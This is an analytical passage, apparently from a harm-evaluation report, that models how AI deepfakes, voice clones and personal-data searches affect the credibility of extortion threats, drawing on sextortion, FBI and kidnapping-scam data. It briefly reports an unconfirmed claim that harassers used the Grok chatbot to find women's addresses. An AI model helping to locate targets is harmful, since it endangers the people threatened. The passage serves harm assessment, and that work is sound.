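Suppose that one threat in a hundred is genuine, meaning that the threatener has what he says he has and will use it if the target refuses. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 90% of genuine threateners show a certain kind of proof and that only 1% of bluffers can produce it. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after seeing the proof are 90 to 99, which means the threat has about a 48% chance of being genuine. Counting gives the same result. Out of 10,000 threats, 100 are genuine and 9,900 are bluffs. Proof accompanies 90 of the genuine threats and 99 of the bluffs, so 90 of the 189 threats with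 proof are genuine.

Now suppose AI gives 80% of bluffers the same proof. That proof then accompanies 7,920 bluffs and the same 90 genuine threats. A target who knows this calculates that the chance of a real threat is 90 in 8,010, or 1.1%, barely more than the 1% they started with. A target who hasn't heard about the change also reasons correctly, but uses the old figures and still arrives at 48%.

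The table combines these beliefs with the $500 demand and the $20,000 loss. It assumes that payment ends the threat and that genuine threateners always punish refusal, and it leaves out fear.

| Illustrative figures for 10,000 threats | Before AI | With AI, targets unaware | With AI, targets informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets who see proof | 189 | 8,010 | 8,010 |
| Their belief that the threat is genuine | 48% | 48% | 1.1% |
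| Targets who pay | 189 | 8,010 | 0 |
| Total paid | $94,500 | $4,005,000 | $0 |
| Genuine threats that targets refuse | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss from follow-through | $200,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

### Whether cheap fakes make threats worthless

One possible objection is that credibility uplift will cancel itself out, because recordings will stop frightening people once anybody can fake them. The principle comes from Fallis (2020), who argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers, although his concern is with knowledge in general. In the example, the ratio that measures the strength of the proof falls from 90 to just over 1, so an informed target learns almost nothing from the proof.

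Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies with a model of signalling borrowed from the study of animals. Deepfakes may well make false positives more likely, on this model, but the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. That would be good for most viewers but less good for the targets of threats, because if most recordings stay trustworthy, people will keep trusting them, including the few made to frighten them.

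The last column of the table supports the objection as far as payments go, but it applies only if every target knows the new figures. If just one in ten is unaware of them, 801 people pay, more than four times as many as before AI. Payments drop below their old level only when about 98% of targets are informed.

Being informed also takes more than having heard of deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so. Someone who trusts their own ear will believe a voice clone they fail to detect, however much they have read about cloning. People may become harder to fool over time. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* suggests that as people learn what deepfakes can do, they may trust all online video less, including authentic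 footage.

Even an informed target may pay if the loss is large enough. Suppose Del Mastro and her husband had known about voice cloning and had put the chance of a real kidnapping at 1.1%. If they valued their daughter's life at $10 million, refusing had an expected cost of more than $110,000, against the $5,400 they paid. On these illustrative figures, paying made sense at any belief above about one in 1,850, though knowing about cloning would also have given them more reason to try to reach her first. Cheap fakes therefore make small threats ineffective long before they do the same to threats to kill.

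The objection also depends on the prior being low. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analyses a case in which it is high. In these attacks the criminals may also claim to have copied the firm's data, which the firm often can't check. The researchers studied 452 attacks, mostly reported to the Dutch police, and in 50.4% of them could not tell even afterwards whether any data had been taken. They model the claim as a signalling game. The criminal knows whether he has the data and chooses whether to show proof, and the victim sees whether he does and decides whether to pay.

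In the calibrated example by Meurs and colleagues, the victim starts out believing there is a 60% chance that the data was stolen. Recovering the files without paying would cost the victim 20 units and publication of the data 10, while paying brings legal and other costs of 10 on top of the ransom. If only real thieves can show proof, a thief can get a ransom of 20 and a bluffer 10, because the victim pays a bluffer only for the locked files. If proof is easy to fake, every attacker shows it, the victim's belief returns to 60%, and thieves and bluffers can each get 16. Thieves then get 4 less and bluffers 6 more, but the average ransom is 16 in both cases because there are more thieves than bluffers. Meurs and colleagues think the most likely outcome in practice is that every attacker claims to have the data.

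In this model, cheap fakes change who profits but leave victims about as badly off as before. This result depends on the strong assumption that the criminal knows exactly how much each victim would pay and demands just less. In the table above, the demand stays at $500 whatever the target believes, so payments can fall or rise sharply.

In the same model, safeguards that make proof harder to fake can increase criminals' profits. In one example, Meurs and colleagues raise the cost of faking proof from 2.5 to 7.5, and the criminals' expected profit rises from 3.95 to 4.95. Bluffers no longer spend anything on fakes, and real thieves can charge more because their proof is more credible. Making fabrication harder is still worth doing where most threats are bluffs, as in the table.

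Disbelief can also increase harm, as the last two rows of the table show. When informed targets ignore all proof, they also ignore the 90 genuine threats that come with it. Follow-through rises from $200,000 to $2 million, far more than the payments that targets made before AI. Smith and Varese, in *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, describe a similar problem in a game-theoretic model of protection rackets. Businesses pay because they fear the Mafia, which encourages fakers to demand money in its name. The businesses sometimes refuse, to filter out the fakers. Some of those they refuse are real Mafiosi, who punish the businesses to restore their own reputation, and once it is restored the fakers return. Smith and Varese conclude that the cycle never ends. But a racketeer depends on his reputation in one town, so he has much more to gain from punishing a single refusal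 than an anonymous stranger does.

### What the audience believes

The argument that fakes lose their force applies to proof that has to convince the target. Someone who receives a fabricated sexual image of herself already knows it is fake, and she can see that the threatener has it. She fears how other people will react if they see it, and her knowledge of deepfakes helps her only if they also know about deepfakes.

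Her belief that he will send the image is *q*, as before, while *L* depends on how likely she thinks the audience is to believe the image is real. Suppose that exposure would cost her $20,000 if people took the image for real and $6,000 if they knew it was fake but looked at it and passed it round anyway. If she thinks there is an even chance that they would believe it, *L* is $13,000. If the public grows more sceptical and she lowers that chance to one in ten, *L* falls to $7,400, and the minimum gap between *q* and *r* at which a $500 payment makes sense rises from about 0.04 to about 0.07. Even if she were sure nobody would believe it, the minimum would rise only to about 0.08, and the actual gap may easily be larger when the threatener can send a file in seconds. These figures are illustrative too, but *L* cannot fall below the loss that remains when the audience knows the image is fake.

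Experiments suggest that audiences don't fully discount a video they know to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a clip in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second of three experiments (275 participants), people who saw the deepfake with no warning gave an average rating of 2.14, while those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake gave 0.62. A control group, who saw a version with the confession drowned out by a slot machine, gave −0.29. The warning removed just over three-fifths of the effect. Even participants who said they believed the warning still relied on the video.

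In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues got a similar result from 1,250 British adults. Their deepfake showed a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who received a warning rated him less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but still more guilty than people who had only read a briefing on the crash.

Some of this has less worrying explanations. The people and events were fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule out an effect of how they framed the task. The warning that Spearing and colleagues used described the content as "likely to be false", which leaves some room for doubt. Both studies also asked about guilt, but an audience that is quite sure a sexual image is fake can still humiliate the person in it. PsyPost's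 *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports work on politicians that comes closer to measuring this kind of harm. Fact-checks made people less likely to think the videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week, but that may not help a pupil who has to go to school in the meantime.

Cheap fakes could help people whose real images a threatener holds, because these targets can now say that the images are fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend" when someone uses it to dismiss inconvenient but genuine footage. Data from Clark and Lewandowsky give some idea of its size. When they falsely told viewers that the genuine bribery footage was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among viewers who got no warning. In their third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seemed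 to confess to eating meat, the same lie lowered the average only from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance. These viewers also heard the claim from researchers before watching the video, and most targets could not arrange that.

### How real targets differ from the model

The formula assumes that the victim calmly compares two probabilities and a price. Meurs and colleagues defend a similar assumption about ransomware victims, though they accept that both victims and criminals may act on impulse. The assumption is harder to defend for a parent or teenager who receives a threat by phone while alone.

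One likely departure from the formula is that people consider the threat and forget the assurance. Cebul and colleagues cite studies in which political elites were more patient than ordinary citizens and reasoned further ahead. They therefore thought the public might focus on the immediate danger and think less about what a threatener would do after getting his way. A target who does this in effect treats *r* as zero, and gives in when, by the formula, refusing is better. This can't fully explain how people respond, since the ordinary Americans in their experiment were more willing to give in when the assurance was credible as well as the threat.

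Panic could have the same effect if a frightened person stops comparing chances and does whatever seems likely to end the danger soonest. It could also make them freeze or hang up. The formula also omits defiance, but the students in Molm's experiments resisted more when the other side had greater power to punish them.

Time pressure matters partly because it prevents checking. Schelling observes that a compellent threat has to leave the target enough time to comply, but not so much that complying becomes unnecessary. The target can use that time to find out whether the threat is real. Del Mastro could have reduced *q* to zero with one call to her daughter, but she called only after paying. Using a phone may also make deepfakes harder to spot, since Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier work in which people were especially poor at detecting them on small screens.

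Shame raises *L*, since much of the loss in sextortion is the shame itself. It affects organisations too, as humiliation is one of four fears that, according to research cited by Meurs and colleagues, may make ransomware victims more willing to pay. Shame probably also harms individuals by keeping them from telling a friend or police officer who might have corrected their estimates of *q* and *r*.

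Age could change every term. A fourteen-year-old may see exposure at school as the end of everything, so *L* has no practical limit, and may have little experience judging whether a stranger means what he says. A child may also have no money. The formula then stops being useful, because the target can't pay *D* however large (*q* − *r*) × *L* becomes. Schelling makes the same point about governments, which can't be coerced into doing what is impossible in the time allowed. The threat fails as coercion, but the child is still afraid and the threatener may still send the images. An evaluator who estimated harm from adult volunteers' willingness to pay would miss both the fear and the possible exposure.

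## Reading the sextortion record

Invented numbers can show how belief in a threat leads to payment or fear, but not how often it does. Estimating that takes real cases, and sextortion of young people is probably the best-documented kind of threat. A US clearinghouse publishes counts of reported cases, and several research groups have surveyed victims, though neither source was designed to measure what AI adds. The counts depend on who has to report and who chooses to, while the surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

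### Reports to the US clearinghouse

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where online platforms and members of the public report suspected child sexual exploitation. In 2022 it began tracking *financial sextortion*, in which the person making the threat wants money. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 36,000 reports of it in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. The total for 2026 had passed 40,000 by August, according to FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation with the Associated Press (AP). NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* gives figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025, which show more clearly when reports rose.

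| Period | Reports of financial sextortion | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 13,842 | 2,300 |
| July to December 2024 | over 22,000 | 3,700 |
| January to June 2025 | 23,593 | 3,900 |
| July to December 2025 | over 26,000 | 4,400 |
| January to August 2026 | over 40,000 | 5,000 to 5,700 |

(The figures for July to December come from subtracting the first half from the year's total. The range for 2026 depends on whether the count ran to the start or the end of August.)

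Comparing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024 suggests that reports grew by 70%. From 2024 to 2025 as a whole, they rose by only 37%, according to NCJTC, a US criminal justice training centre. The half-year figure is larger because reports jumped in mid-2024. The monthly average was 60% higher in the second half of that year than in the first, and no later increase in the table is as steep.

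A change in the law may explain part of the jump. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act. According to NCMEC, it requires platforms to report online enticement and child sex trafficking in the same way as child sexual abuse material. NCMEC counts sextortion as a kind of enticement, so platforms may have started to report cases that they previously did not.

A legal duty to report can greatly increase the number of reports. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. Reports of enticement also increased. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, gave a rise of 192% for 2024, and a further rise of 156% in 2025 brought the total to 1.4 million.

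Sextortion reports grew much more slowly than enticement reports. NCJA's *Teen boys increasingly targeted in sextortion via social media* summarises a study of CyberTipline data by NCMEC and Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against the sexual abuse of children online. There were just over 80,500 enticement reports in 2022, and sextortion reports averaged 812 a week in the year to August 2023, or about 42,000 a year. By 2025, enticement reports had multiplied by 17, while sextortion reports of all kinds had roughly doubled to more than 80,000, according to NCJTC. If the new duty had inflated both counts to the same degree, the sextortion figure would be far higher, so the law probably explains less of its rise. But many of the new enticement reports may describe sextortion in too little detail for anyone to label it.

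Changes in reporting can also lower the count. CyberTipline reports of every kind fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and WWAY's *NC Center for Missing Persons warns of rising online threats targeting children* says experts suspect a change in reporting methods. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) found that some recent changes by tech companies have left young people more vulnerable, and FRONTLINE says these include steps to increase privacy. Platforms can report only what they can see, so a change that hid messages from them could lower the count while threats increased.

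Surveys of young people don't depend on what platforms must report. FRONTLINE cites researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University, who found that the share of US middle and high school students reporting sextortion had tripled in a decade, to nearly 15%. At least part of the increase is therefore probably real. But that decade began years before convincing AI image tools existed, which is another reason not to treat the rise as a measure of AI's effect.

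### Demands and compliance in Thorn's survey

Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the US online in autumn 2024. Of these, 285 (24%) said that before they turned 18 someone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something. Among those aged 13 to 17, the figure was 20%. Many of these victims would never appear in official figures. Only 14% of the victims had gone to the police and 24% had used a platform's reporting tools, while 16% had told nobody.

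Estimates of how common sextortion is vary widely. In 2023, 6% of the 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 in another Thorn survey said it had happened to them. Thorn says the gap between the two surveys could reflect margin of error, the question's position at the end of the earlier survey, or a real increase. The earlier survey also included much younger children. Wolbers and colleagues at the Australian Institute of Criminology (2025) found that 11% of Australian adolescents had experienced sextortion. Henry and Umbach (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that about one in seven had experienced it, as had just over a fifth of those aged 18 to 24.

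Thorn asked the 285 victims what the threatener had wanted and what they had done in response. They could choose several answers to each question.

| Demand | Victims who faced it | Victims who did it |
|---|---|---|
| More sexual images of the victim | 39% | 18% |
| A meeting in person | 31% | 14% |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship | 25% | 14% |
| Money | 22% | 7% |
| Sexual activity online | 19% | 12% |
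| Sexual images of someone else | 17% | 10% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 15% |

Men and boys were much more likely than women and girls to face demands for money (36% against 13%), and less likely to face demands for more images (29% against 43%). Demands for money also seem to have become more common. In Wolak and Finkelhor's *Sextortion*, a 2016 study of 1,631 victims aged 18 to 25, only 9% reported such a demand. In a 2023 survey by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, the figure was 48%. These samples are hard to compare, because Wolak and Finkelhor found respondents mainly through Facebook adverts, while Thorn surveyed young people in general.

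The tipline gives a very different picture from Thorn's survey. More than 50,000 of the roughly 80,000 sextortion reports that NCMEC received in 2025 were financial. In Thorn's survey, victims of a former partner or a classmate were slightly more likely than victims of strangers to tell a platform or the police, so reluctance to report doesn't seem to explain the difference. Platforms may find organised scams easier to spot, and some of the survey's cases date from before late 2021, when Thorn thinks financial sextortion began to surge. An evaluator who relied on tipline reports alone would think mostly of strangers who want money and would miss much of what young people describe.

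Dividing one column of the table by the other gives only a rough success rate, because Thorn did not publish how many of the people who faced a particular demand met it. By this estimate, about a third of demands for money worked, compared with nearly half of demands for more images and just over half of demands about a relationship. Teenagers often have no money to send, which may explain the difference better than victims doubting the threat.

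Age made a difference too. Among victims who were 16 or 17 at the time, 29% faced a demand for money and 4% paid, compared with 23% and 11% of those who were 12 or younger. The older group was also far more likely to have done none of the things on Thorn's list (61% against 34%). Older teenagers may be better at judging threats, but the younger victims were also more likely to be dealing with an adult, and the younger group included only 49 people.

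Of all victims, 57% did at least one thing on the list, though only 7% paid. Fifteen per cent hurt themselves, but only 9% faced a demand to do so, which means at least 6% hurt themselves without being told to. When adding up the harm from a threat, those cases belong under fear rather than compliance.

### How often threateners followed through

In Thorn's sample, 17% of victims knew that the threatener had carried out a threat. Most often this meant spreading the image or personal information, which happened to 12% of victims. Since 72% had been threatened with this, about one in six of them knew it had happened. The real figure may be higher, because an image can circulate without the victim finding out.

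Outcomes depended heavily on who made the threat. Thirty-six percent of victims knew the threatener offline, and roughly half of these said the person was a current or former partner. Among all victims who knew the threatener offline, 24% said the threatener had spread their image or information, and 9% experienced physical intimidation or harm. Among the 61% who knew the threatener only online, threateners spread images or information about a quarter as often.

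People threatened by someone they didn't know offline were far less likely to have the threat carried out, but almost as likely to harm themselves (13%, compared with 17% of those who knew the threatener offline). The groups are too small for precise comparisons, and a few of these people harmed themselves because the threatener demanded it. Still, the similar rates are what we would expect if much of the harm comes from believing the threat.

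The payment figures suggest that threats may be more credible when the victim knows the threatener offline. Among these victims, 17% faced a demand for money and 9% paid. Among victims of online strangers, 25% faced a demand and 6% paid. So roughly half of the demands from people known offline succeeded, compared with a quarter of those from online strangers. Dutton and colleagues would predict this, because a shared history gives a target reasons to believe the threat. But only about 20 people in the survey paid anything, and threateners who know their victims, such as classmates, may ask for less money.

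The 17% includes both victims who refused and victims who complied, so it can't show whether *q* should be higher than *r*. Suppose 40 out of every 100 victims comply and threateners carry out their threats against 17. If all 17 are victims who refused, the risk is 28% for those who refuse and zero for those who comply, so complying protects victims. If threateners ignore whether victims complied, the risk is 17% for both groups and complying makes no difference. Thorn's published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

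### The student in Lagos

FRONTLINE and AP reported one threat from both the victim's and the scammer's side. A Canadian teenager sent a nude photo to someone he thought was a girl, who then demanded money and threatened to post it to his family, friends and boss. The "girl" was Ayomide, a Nigerian student in his early twenties, who later showed the reporters his chat histories. The teenager said he panicked and sent $500. When he asked whether they were done, Ayomide told him it wasn't that simple.

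By then the teenager no longer believed the girl was real, but that didn't help him, because whoever was on the other end still had the photo. Thorn's figures suggest that this is common. Of the victims who knew the threatener only online, 45% believed the person had lied about who they were. Advice on spotting fake profiles is useful before someone sends an image, but it does little to weaken a threat made afterward.

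The new demand after the payment is an example of the assurance problem Schelling noticed among ordinary blackmailers. The problem is worse when the demand is for images, the most common demand in Thorn's survey, because each new picture gives the threatener more to threaten with. Thorn describes victims caught in continuous cycles of compliance and exploitation, though it did not measure how often a further demand followed compliance.

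One case can't show how often any of this happens, and Ayomide chose which chats to share from among his successful scams. He and other scammers told the reporters that they had learned from friends, and some beginners in Nigeria join groups called "Hustle Kingdoms", where an experienced scammer trains them for a share of their earnings. The help already available from friends and experienced scammers is part of the baseline for judging how much a model's advice would add.

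### Images that were never real

Thorn also asked victims how the threatener had obtained an image. Forty-four percent said they had been threatened with one they had knowingly shared, and most of those had felt pressured, tricked or forced into sharing it. The same proportion said someone had recorded them or taken a screenshot without their consent.

Other victims faced threats with false images. Thirteen per cent said that the threatener had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them, and 23% said that the threatener had claimed a photo of someone else was of them. Respondents could choose both answers, so between 23% and 36% had faced a false image. One 13-year-old girl described a school bully who falsely told people that a naked picture was of her.

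A threatener who has no real image of the target can pass off someone else's photo without using AI. An evaluator should therefore compare a deepfake with the borrowed photo that the threatener might have used instead, rather than with no image at all. The deepfake is probably more convincing to the audience because it shows the target's own face. The size of that advantage is unclear because Thorn did not report whether victims of deepfakes complied more often than victims of borrowed photos. A ban on tools that make fake nude images would not prevent the use of borrowed photos.

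AI may be changing who can become a target. Offenders used to trick or coerce young people into sending images, but Canada's national tipline, Cybertip.ca, warned in October 2026 that they are increasingly skipping this step and making fake ones. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) reports that they often need only a profile picture. Many of the young people who contacted the tipline had paid. The warning gives no figures for "increasingly" or "many", and the tactic dates back to at least 2024, when Cybertip.ca's *Fake images cause real harm* carried a notice about offenders who put a young person's face into a sexual photo or video.

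Figures from Canada and Britain confirm that fake sexual images of children are common, but they don't show how often the images are used in threats. C3P's *AI deepfakes* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Cybertip.ca, had processed close to 4,000 sexual deepfakes of young people in a year. Some of these came from incidents at school, and the centre gives no total for extortion. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a charity that gets sexual images of children taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) reports that hundreds of under-18s who asked for help with sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated. A child may ask for this help without having been threatened.

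If Cybertip.ca is right about the trend, AI's main effect may be to increase the number of threats. Someone who can fabricate a sexual image can threaten anyone with a photo online, without having to find a person who will send a real one. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn that he couldn't become a victim because he had never taken such a picture. A 15-year-old in the same survey thought that he could become one because of deepfakes. An experiment that measured only how convincing each fake was would miss this increase in possible targets.

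### Self-harm and suicide

Some young people have died by suicide after sextortion, and published counts of these deaths differ. WWAY, citing NCMEC's 2024 findings, reports at least 36 such deaths among boys in the US since 2021. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst cited by FRONTLINE, counts more than 60 worldwide among people under 18 since the end of 2021.

These figures are compatible. NCMEC's covers boys in one country, while Raffile's covers all under-18s worldwide and had more time to grow because it appeared later, in November 2026. Raffile also counts only deaths that followed financial sextortion. Both count only known cases, and a case becomes known only if someone finds the messages and connects them with the death, so the true number could well be higher. But a suicide rarely has a single cause, and a tally can't show which of these young people would otherwise have lived.

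Dividing the deaths by the number of reports would not give a meaningful estimate of the risk either, because many victims never report and the two figures cover different places and years. The Wisconsin and Florida researchers provide better evidence, having found that teenagers who had experienced sextortion were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. This is a correlation, and threateners may have more success with teenagers who are already isolated or unhappy, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss.

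In Thorn's survey, self-harm was also more common among LGBTQ+ victims (28%) than among others (10%). LGBTQ+ victims were twice as likely to say that the threatener had followed through (26% against 13%), so their greater distress may partly reflect worse treatment. Exposure could also reveal some LGBTQ+ victims' sexuality to people who didn't know about it, which would make the same threat more frightening, but Thorn did not test this explanation.

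Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) cites older surveys in which 24% of victims had seen a mental health or medical practitioner because of what happened and 12% had moved to a new neighbourhood or town. These less extreme effects are easier to overlook, but both count as harm from fear, even if the threatener never released an image. The deaths are harder to classify because the counts don't show how many of the young people died before anyone had exposed them.

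### Why victims believed the threat

None of these figures measures threat credibility directly. Thorn asked victims what they did, but not how likely they thought the threatener was to follow through. A victim who sent money presumably took the threat seriously. But the 43% who took none of the actions on Thorn's list could include people who dismissed the threat as well as people who were frightened for weeks. Blocking the threatener, as 44% of victims did, is just as hard to interpret, since it might reflect either disbelief or panic.

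The survey gives a rough idea of how often threateners used AI-made images, at least up to 2024. With 285 victims, the margin of error on the 13% figure is about four percentage points either way. That range includes the 11% that Ó Ciardha and colleagues gave for reports of financial sextortion. Both figures may now be too low. Thorn's respondents were as old as 20 and described events from before they turned 18, in some cases years before anyone could easily make a convincing fake. The 13% is an average over all those years, and the tools have improved since. The figure also depends on victims' judgement, and they can't always tell whether AI or ordinary photo editing produced a fake.

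Threateners can use AI without making fake nudes. They might generate a profile picture or get help writing in a language they speak badly. These uses are even harder to see in the data because victims often can't detect them. Thorn asked whether the person had lied about their identity, but not how they had made the lie convincing. NCMEC's 2024 findings, as WWAY summarises them, include a 1,325% rise in reports involving generative AI, but this figure covers every kind of exploitation and includes only cases where someone recognised the AI.

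A larger survey could at least compare victims who faced different kinds of image. If 7% of those threatened with a borrowed photo paid and 14% of those threatened with a deepfake did, reliably detecting the difference would take about 300 victims in each group. Only about 3% of Thorn's respondents had faced a deepfake, so finding 300 would mean surveying nearly 10,000 young people. Even then, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because threateners choose their methods. Someone who already has a real image has little reason to fake one, and someone skilled enough to make a good fake may also be better at the rest of the extortion.

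## Finding what AI adds to other kinds of threat

A sextortionist without a real image could use someone else's photo long before he could generate a deepfake. Other threats also predate AI, so it is useful to ask which part of each one AI has made easier or more convincing. The evidence on these threats is thinner than for sextortion and consists mostly of complaints to the police, news reports and what AI developers find on their own systems.

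### Four contributions

AI can help a threatener in at least four ways. It can fabricate proof, such as a cloned voice. It can also find personal details in public or stolen information. A stranger who knows where a woman works and what her children are called seems more able to hurt her, even if nothing he sends is fabricated. AI can keep a conversation going in the target's language for longer than the threatener's patience or language skills would allow. Finally, it can help one person make more threats.

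Making more attempts doesn't make any one of them more credible. If one call in a hundred succeeds, a caller who goes from 1,000 calls to 10,000 goes from ten victims to a hundred, with no credibility uplift per call. A better fake might instead double the success rate, which would give him 20 victims from the original 1,000 calls. Someone who knew only the number of victims could not tell whether the caller had made more calls or more convincing ones. Higher volume may even reduce credibility eventually, because people who have had the same call three times learn to hang up.

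### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often victims notice AI. It covers complaints the public made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and marks those that mention AI.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
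| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 (2.0%) | $122.5 million | $2.9 million (2.4%) |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 (3.5%) | $27.7 million | $1.4 million (5.2%) |
| Threats of violence | 4,826 | 95 (2.0%) | $9.5 million | $9,576 (0.1%) |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 (0.4%) | $32.3 million | $0 |

People who complained of extortion mentioned AI about as often as everyone else did, and a third as often as victims of investment fraud. Their losses averaged about $1,670 when they mentioned AI and $1,370 when they didn't. More credible threats could explain the higher average, but so could a handful of large payments.

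The true shares could be much higher, because victims can report only the AI they notice. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. A Gallup survey, which Arshad cites, found that 12% of the scams American adults described involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the FBI's overall share. Victims can also mistake a good human mimic for AI.

Financial loss is a particularly poor measure of harm from threats of violence. The 95 complaints that mentioned AI reported losses averaging about $100, which doesn't show how frightened the people who filed them were.

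### Fake kidnappings

In a *virtual kidnapping*, a caller demands a ransom for someone who hasn't been kidnapped. The FBI says the crime is at least two decades old, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026). Before voice cloning, callers needed a phone, a frightening story and a target who couldn't immediately reach the supposed victim. They couldn't produce the supposed victim's voice, and cloning could make the most difference by supplying it.

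The technical side of voice cloning is fairly well established. Arshad reports a test in which McAfee, a security company, used three seconds of someone's speech to produce a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. But a match score doesn't measure how a parent would interpret the clone over the phone. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, has found that people lower their guard when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. This suggests that a clone would be more convincing than a stranger's sobbing. However, Hyun's field is marketing, and it's hard to say how far her finding applies to a panicked parent, who may no longer be listening carefully to timbre.

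Pictures are a less clear case. In December 2025, the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* warned that criminals were altering photos from social media and sending them to families as evidence that they held a relative. A close look often reveals mistakes, such as a missing scar or wrong body proportions, and the criminals sometimes limit how long the family can look. The warning never mentions AI, but journalists reported it as a warning about AI, as in Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns*. They were probably right that some of the images come from AI tools, since the FBI later listed the warning as further reading in the AI chapter of its annual report. But people have altered photos with ordinary editing software for decades, and the warning doesn't rule out that these criminals did the same. The two methods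 might work equally well on a family that sees a picture for a few seconds.

Loss figures for fake kidnappings are scarce. The December warning gives none, and the annual report doesn't list the crime separately. The nearest figure is just over $5 million in 2025 for "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a loved one in trouble. If every victim had lost as much as Del Mastro did, that total would represent over 900 families. However, the FBI counts these scams under romance and confidence fraud, and they include many kinds of emergency, so some victims will have heard a plea for help but no threat. It is also unclear from the wording whether the total includes distress scams without a cloned voice. Axios quotes a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that US losses to fraud using generative AI will reach $40 billion by 2027, but that includes much more than fake kidnappings.

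AI may also help callers find personal details. Teresa Murray of the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, told reporters that scammers can use AI to search leaked data and public posts to find out who is related to whom and who is travelling. Such information affects which families a caller picks and how believable he sounds. ThreatRoundup, which relays her comment, gives no cases or figures to support it.

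Two other features of these calls do not depend on AI. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned in November 2026 that callers can make a relative's name appear on the target's screen, which they do by faking the caller's number. The man who called Del Mastro also kept her following his instructions for hours, and if he used AI at all, it was for a few seconds near the beginning.

### Threats of violence

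Anyone can send a death threat without proving anything. Targets look for signs that the sender knows where to find them and means what he says. In most documented cases, synthetic images and video have a slightly different effect from such signs.

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group that had campaigned against video games glorifying rape. In 2025 she received hundreds of harassing posts, some with realistic pictures of her own violent death. In some videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. She told The New York Times (*AI is making death threats way more realistic*, 2025) that details like this made the threats feel more real, and the threats traumatised her despite her years in activism. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained in the same article that faking a person's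 likeness once took many photos and now takes a single profile picture.

The pictures of Roper dead included personal details of her face and dress, and they seem to have raised her fear directly, whether or not they changed her estimate of the danger. They were not fabricated proof, since she knew she was alive and a picture of her dead is not evidence that anybody could kill her. An evaluator who measured only threat credibility could miss the added fear.

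Some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to research where the women lived and which cafés they went to. Nobody has confirmed this, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper. If the claim is true, this use was more dangerous than the pictures, because an address makes an attack possible.

A case from Florida suggests that a video can be frightening with little or no AI. In September 2023 a man posted a three-minute animation on TikTok in which a figure resembling Judge Jennifer Johnson is hacked and shot to death. The 19th's *‘Not a way to live’* (2025) describes it as an AI video, but according to The New York Times, he most likely made it with the character editor in Grand Theft Auto 5, a 2013 video game. If so, AI contributed nothing. In her own account, Johnson emphasizes what the man knew about her. He named her and talked about her divorce,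 her remarriage, her children, and where she lived and worked.

Johnson immediately reported the video to the FBI, her sheriff and the state police. She recalls hearing that "it's usually the ones that bark, don't bite", and says that five months passed before anyone took the threat seriously. A court later convicted the man and gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years. Most of the abuse of Roper appeared on X, which removed some of the posts but told her that others showing her violent death broke no rules. When she posted examples herself, X locked her account for gratuitous gore.

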